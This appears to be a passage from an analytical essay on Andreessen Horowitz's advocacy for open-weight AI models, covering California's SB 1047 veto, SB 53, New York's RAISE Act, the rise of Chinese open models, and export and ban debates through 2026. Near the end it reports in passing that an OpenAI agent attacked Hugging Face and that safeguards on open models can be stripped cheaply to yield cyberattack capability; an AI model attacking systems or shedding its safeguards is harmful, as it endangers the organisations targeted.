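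Supporters replied that the final text required developers to take reasonable care, which falls well short of a guarantee. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable. A developer could publish a model if careful tests showed that it gave no serious help with mass-casualty weapons. If the tests showed that it did give such help, and anyone could remove the safeguards for a few hundred dollars, supporters saw the developer's lack of control over copies as the best reason not to publish.

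This answers the charge that the bill would have banned open source, but it doesn't remove the deterrent to releasing open models. Courts would have decided what "reasonable" meant, perhaps years after a release, and a publisher that became worried in the meantime could not have recalled its model. Any estimate of how many releases this would have prevented is a guess. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the software company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

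### The veto

Both chambers passed the amended bill by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and he asked for rules based on empirical study of what AI systems can do.

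The veto was the result a16z wanted, but Newsom accepted only some of the firm's reasons. Midha had also attacked the computing threshold and wanted the law to focus on misuse. But Newsom's point about small models suggests wider regulation, whereas Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer". Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not base the veto on the difficulties of open-weight developers.

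After the veto, Casado made the case more carefully. He argued that policymakers should first establish what AI makes possible that the internet and ordinary software do not, and then regulate that difference. This is the idea of marginal risk again, and it has the weakness NTIA had admitted in its own test, since proof of a new danger may come only after release.

On 1 November a16z and Microsoft set out a shared policy in *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), signed by Andreessen, Horowitz, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief executive Satya Nadella. They wanted regulation only where its benefits outweighed its costs, including the costs to startups, along with rules aimed at misuse and a framework that "protects open source". Microsoft was an unexpected ally, because in May Casado and Boyle had quoted Smith as one of the Big Tech voices for stronger controls.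 They had also recalled that Microsoft's former chief executive Steve Ballmer once called the open-source system Linux "a cancer".

Microsoft may have changed its mind, or a16z may have misjudged it. The two companies' interests overlap, since a startup with free weights still needs computing power, which Microsoft rents out. In the statement, Microsoft described its infrastructure as an investment that only a Big Tech company could afford. Andreessen and Horowitz signed the statement four months after warning that incumbents try to strangle startups "in the cradle".

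### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom also convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating the largest models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That largely addresses the complaint about startups, because a startup can raise a lot of money and still have little revenue.

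SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers, but it drops the duties in SB 1047 that they could not fulfil. Large developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed. They do not have to be able to shut a model down, and the law does not ban releases that carry an unreasonable risk. The security practices they must describe concern "unreleased" weights, so developers can still choose to release them.

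New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act has no general exemption for open weights either. Under both laws, a company like Meta would have to explain how it assesses a model before publishing the weights, but it would not have to control the copies afterwards.

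## Chinese open models and the test of the argument, 2025 to 2026

During the fight over SB 1047, Ion Stoica predicted that foreign open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Newsom vetoed the bill, but by one measure Chinese models overtook American ones anyway. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that total downloads of Chinese models had passed those of American models by August 2025, eleven months after the veto. By March 2026 the gap was more than 400 million downloads.

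The Chinese developer DeepSeek had caused the alarm in January 2025 by publishing the weights of R1, which performed about as well as leading American models. American technology stocks fell sharply when investors learned how little it had cost to build (Fortune, 2025). Alibaba's Qwen models then spread much further, and in July 2026 the startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

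a16z's argument moved with the market. Until 2025 its partners mostly described open models as something that regulators might take away from American startups. Afterwards they increasingly described them as infrastructure that China was supplying to the world. Midha told the Riyadh audience in Fortune's report that, apart from Mistral's models and some small American ones, open source was "really China's game right now". On The a16z Show, the firm's podcast, Andreessen said in February 2026 that the world would run on either American or Chinese AI.

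a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026) introduces an interview with Beyang Liu of the coding company Sourcegraph, whose team traced every competitive open coding model it tested to a Chinese lab. The introduction says American companies have gone quiet since Llama 3 because of "regulatory fear". The dates don't fit that explanation well. Meta published the largest version of Llama 3.1 while SB 1047 was pending and Llama 4 in April 2025, and OpenAI published two open-weight models that August. China's lead also kept growing after the White House endorsed open models in July 2025. Early hostility to open models may have discouraged some releases, but a developer that can sell access to a model also has an ordinary commercial reason to keep the weights private.

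The new emphasis is also in tension with the old one. A startup can build on Qwen as cheaply as on Llama and can modify either. If the aim is to lower barriers for startups, the model developer's nationality matters only where it affects security, future supply or the model's behavior.

### The April 2026 programme

In April 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's Jai Ramaswamy, who had argued against SB 1047 for the firm, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, wrote the fullest version of the firm's new case. They argued that whoever supplies the models others build on will shape the norms of the world's AI systems, so American policy should both promote and protect open models.

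Policymakers would speak up for open models and then promote them through public procurement. Agencies would consider open tools on equal terms, avoid tenders that demand a particular proprietary product, and compare the total cost of ownership, including moving data later. Government would also fund open development. A proposed National AI Competitiveness Institute would give startups and researchers affordable access to computing power, data and testing tools. Andreessen's 2023 plan had offered startups no government help.

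The protections begin with liability, which Ramaswamy and Perault wanted to place on whoever uses a model to cause harm rather than on the developer that published it. They pointed out that one organisation may train a model, another host it and a third sell the finished product, and that the seller is usually responsible. This approach works for the invoice company, which knows its customers and controls its product, but less well when a criminal downloads the weights and runs them at home, because there is no seller.

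They also warned against "bans in disguise", meaning duties that a publisher of weights cannot perform. Their example was a duty to revoke licences, since open-source licences are irrevocable by definition. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 imposes such a duty, requiring large providers to revoke the licence of anyone who disables a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A closed provider can cut off that customer, but Meta could not cut off someone who already had a copy of Llama.

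### How many startups use Chinese models?

Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The number appears to come from a remark by Casado, in print by August 2025, about the entrepreneurs who pitch to a16z: "I'd say there's an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model." Casado was giving his impression of the companies that came to one firm, but eight months later his colleagues presented the number as a statistic about developers in general.

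In the April version of Casado's claim, the 80% that use Chinese models is a share of the American startups that use open models. Some readers took it as a share of all American startups. If 20 to 30 of every 100 startups use open models, then 16 to 24 use Chinese ones. If half use open models, the number is 40.

The essay also says that Chinese open models made up as much as 30% of "all AI usage" in some weeks of 2025. This figure comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that a16z carried out with OpenRouter, the gateway in which it had invested. The 30% is a share of only the tokens that passed through OpenRouter, and the average over the year was nearer 13%. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that buy straight from Anthropic, so the study probably understates closed models' share. It also misses companies that run Qwen on their own servers.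 Because the study counts tokens, one busy coding agent can outweigh thousands of small customers.

### The 70% price cut

The same essay claims that switching from closed to open models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved consumers $25 billion. The claim rests on a working paper by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who also used OpenRouter's data. They looked for cases where customers paid for a closed model although a cheaper open one had scored better, and calculated the effect of moving that demand to the open model. They then extrapolated from OpenRouter to the whole market to get $24.8 billion.

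Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens in their data and earned about 96% of the revenue, according to ITPro. A closed token therefore brought in (96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 6 times as much as an open one. If an open token costs $1 and a closed one $6, the average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 1 = $5. Moving all closed traffic to open models would lower the average to $1, an 80% cut. A 70% cut would require moving seven-eighths of it, if all closed tokens cost the same. The headline saving therefore assumes that most customers switch models and that hosting prices don't change.

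Nagle and Yue suspected that switching costs, brand loyalty or lack of information kept customers with closed models. But OpenRouter's customers can change models very easily, which suggests that some of them were paying for qualities that tests don't measure. MIT Sloan summarised the study as finding that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release. For some work, customers need the remaining 10%. Jon Gordner, the co-founder of a new software company, said in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that a cheaper model saves no money if his team then spends two or three weeks fixing its mistakes. He also thought OpenAI and Anthropic were selling subscriptions below cost to attract customers, and expected to look at Chinese models once that ended.

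The balance on OpenRouter has since reversed. The investor Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that by about the middle of 2026 open models generated 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, that would be only about 27% of spending. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

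### Use and need

Large companies have adopted Chinese models too. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support, where an assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. But Airbnb told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", and a company of its size could pay for a closed model. Its use of Qwen shows that open models are good enough for a demanding job, but it is little evidence of whether a new company could do without them.

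Cursor is a better example for a16z's argument. It grew using closed models, then built its own model, Composer 2, on a version of Kimi. This made it less dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic, which also sell rival coding tools. The example supports a16z's point about changing suppliers more than its point about the cost of entry.

That part also gained support in June 2026, when the US government prohibited foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Interconnects noted the prohibition in arguing against a ban on open source. A Berlin startup that had built its product on one of those models would have had to find another at once. Nobody could have cut off its access to a copy of Qwen on its own server. So such a company may need an open model as a backup even if it uses a closed one every day.

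### The July letter

The release of Kimi K3 prompted talk of a ban. Officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and security warnings that would discourage the use of Chinese models, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had looked at putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a government licence to access the labs' technology.

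Constantin (2026), in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*, reported that nearly 200 American startups had warned that a ban would put hundreds of startups out of business and give the market to Anthropic. They had an interest in saying so, and nobody can check the number. A company's survival would depend on how much of its money it spends on tokens. Suppose the invoice company earns $100,000 a month, keeps $15,000 as profit and spends $4,000 on an open model. A closed model at six times the price would cost $24,000, turning the profit into a $5,000 loss. If the company spent only $400 on the open model, the closed one would cost $2,000 more, leaving a profit of $13,000. A ban on Chinese models alone would hurt less, because some companies could switch to open models from America or France.

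On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions. The copy in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has 25 signatories, including a16z, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Y Combinator. The later copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX and DoorDash, but neither copy lists Anthropic.

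The signatories made nearly the same competition argument as a16z, and added that open weights create rivalry among sellers of chips, applications and services. They also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control released copies and modified versions are hard to trace. In 2023, a16z had dismissed this concern. The signatories asked for shared computing and datasets, and for no "premature restrictions".

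OpenAI's signature does not fit the theory that owners of closed models want the government to suppress open ones, though signing may have required little of the company. In the same week, Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing that open source could prove dangerous, and that they were accused in return of seeking regulatory capture. Many other signatories sell chips, cloud computing or hosting, and free weights bring them customers.

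Dario Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (*Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*, 2026). He wanted mandatory safety testing for every model, open or closed, before release. The dispute with a16z is therefore about what happens when a model fails such a test. The owner of a closed model can release it behind filters and monitor its use, but a publisher of weights would have to change the model itself or withhold it.

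Ben Horowitz had given his own defence the day before in a podcast episode (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026, *Ben Horowitz*). He discussed why he considers open models critical for security, innovation and competition, and what would follow if a few labs came to dominate the industry.

The US government did not ban Chinese open-weight models. By mid-October it had not put any of their developers on the Entity List over claims of copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress had meanwhile advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November officials were discussing what Reuters called a "name and shame" campaign, a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese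 models they use.

### Who pays for the next model?

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers had bought because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen argued that models would be harder to remove, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

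They agreed with a16z that companies adopt these models for their low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best. They also wanted an American open-weight initiative. But Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Ramaswamy and Perault had urged governments not to ban the development or use of open-source tools. The two positions are compatible if a government may choose what it buys for itself, but a startup using Qwen would still have to replace it to sell to federal contractors.

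The report's account of developers' finances is its most useful part for judging a16z's argument. Leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and are supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some new licences require large business customers to negotiate separate terms with the developer, and the House Homeland Security Committee cited reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreigners' use of the strongest models. The chairmen are hostile sources, but developers still need some way to fund expensive models that they give away.

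If Alibaba stopped publishing weights tomorrow, the invoice company could keep using its current copy of Qwen indefinitely, but it could not get the next version. Models improve every few months, so a frozen model may put a company at a disadvantage within a year. Its independence from suppliers is therefore real but temporary. Competition among publishers would solve this, but there are few American ones. Reuters listed Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Nvidia has a lasting reason to keep publishing, because people who run its models tend to need its chips. Meta can stop whenever its strategy changes, and Reflection will have to earn its money some other way. The House chairmen concluded that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands.

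a16z could answer the old objection about concentrated power for startups that build products, but the objection regains some force here. Those startups rely on free models whose supply depends on the plans of a few large companies and, increasingly, on Chinese industrial policy.

### Attackers and defenders

The safety argument has also changed since NTIA found in 2024 that evidence of serious harm was lacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools unaided, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American labs compete with Zhipu, and the House chairmen made the report public. But NIST, the government's standards agency, separately called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight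 model yet in this field.

If the comparison holds, this is marginal risk in NTIA's sense, since publication gave everyone an ability that the owner of the closed model had withheld. The comparison also puts NTIA's "policymaking runway" for cyberattacks at about five months, while commenters in 2024 had put the runway at six months to a year and a half. The chairmen added that anyone can remove the safeguards from the Zhipu model for a few thousand dollars.

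Evidence from actual attacks is thinner. The chairmen pointed to South Korea, where several large banks suffered breaches in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence of which tool the attacker chose, but a closed model might have worked as well.

The July signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' own. Hugging Face's experience offers some support for this. Axios mentioned that an OpenAI agent attacked the company in 2026, and Hugging Face has reportedly used a Chinese open model for defence. A defender who holds the weights can examine malicious code without a supplier's permission or a closed model's refusals. OpenAI's leading models are also closed, and keeping their weights private had not prevented the attack. A closed model offered to vetted defenders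 might have worked just as well without also arming attackers.
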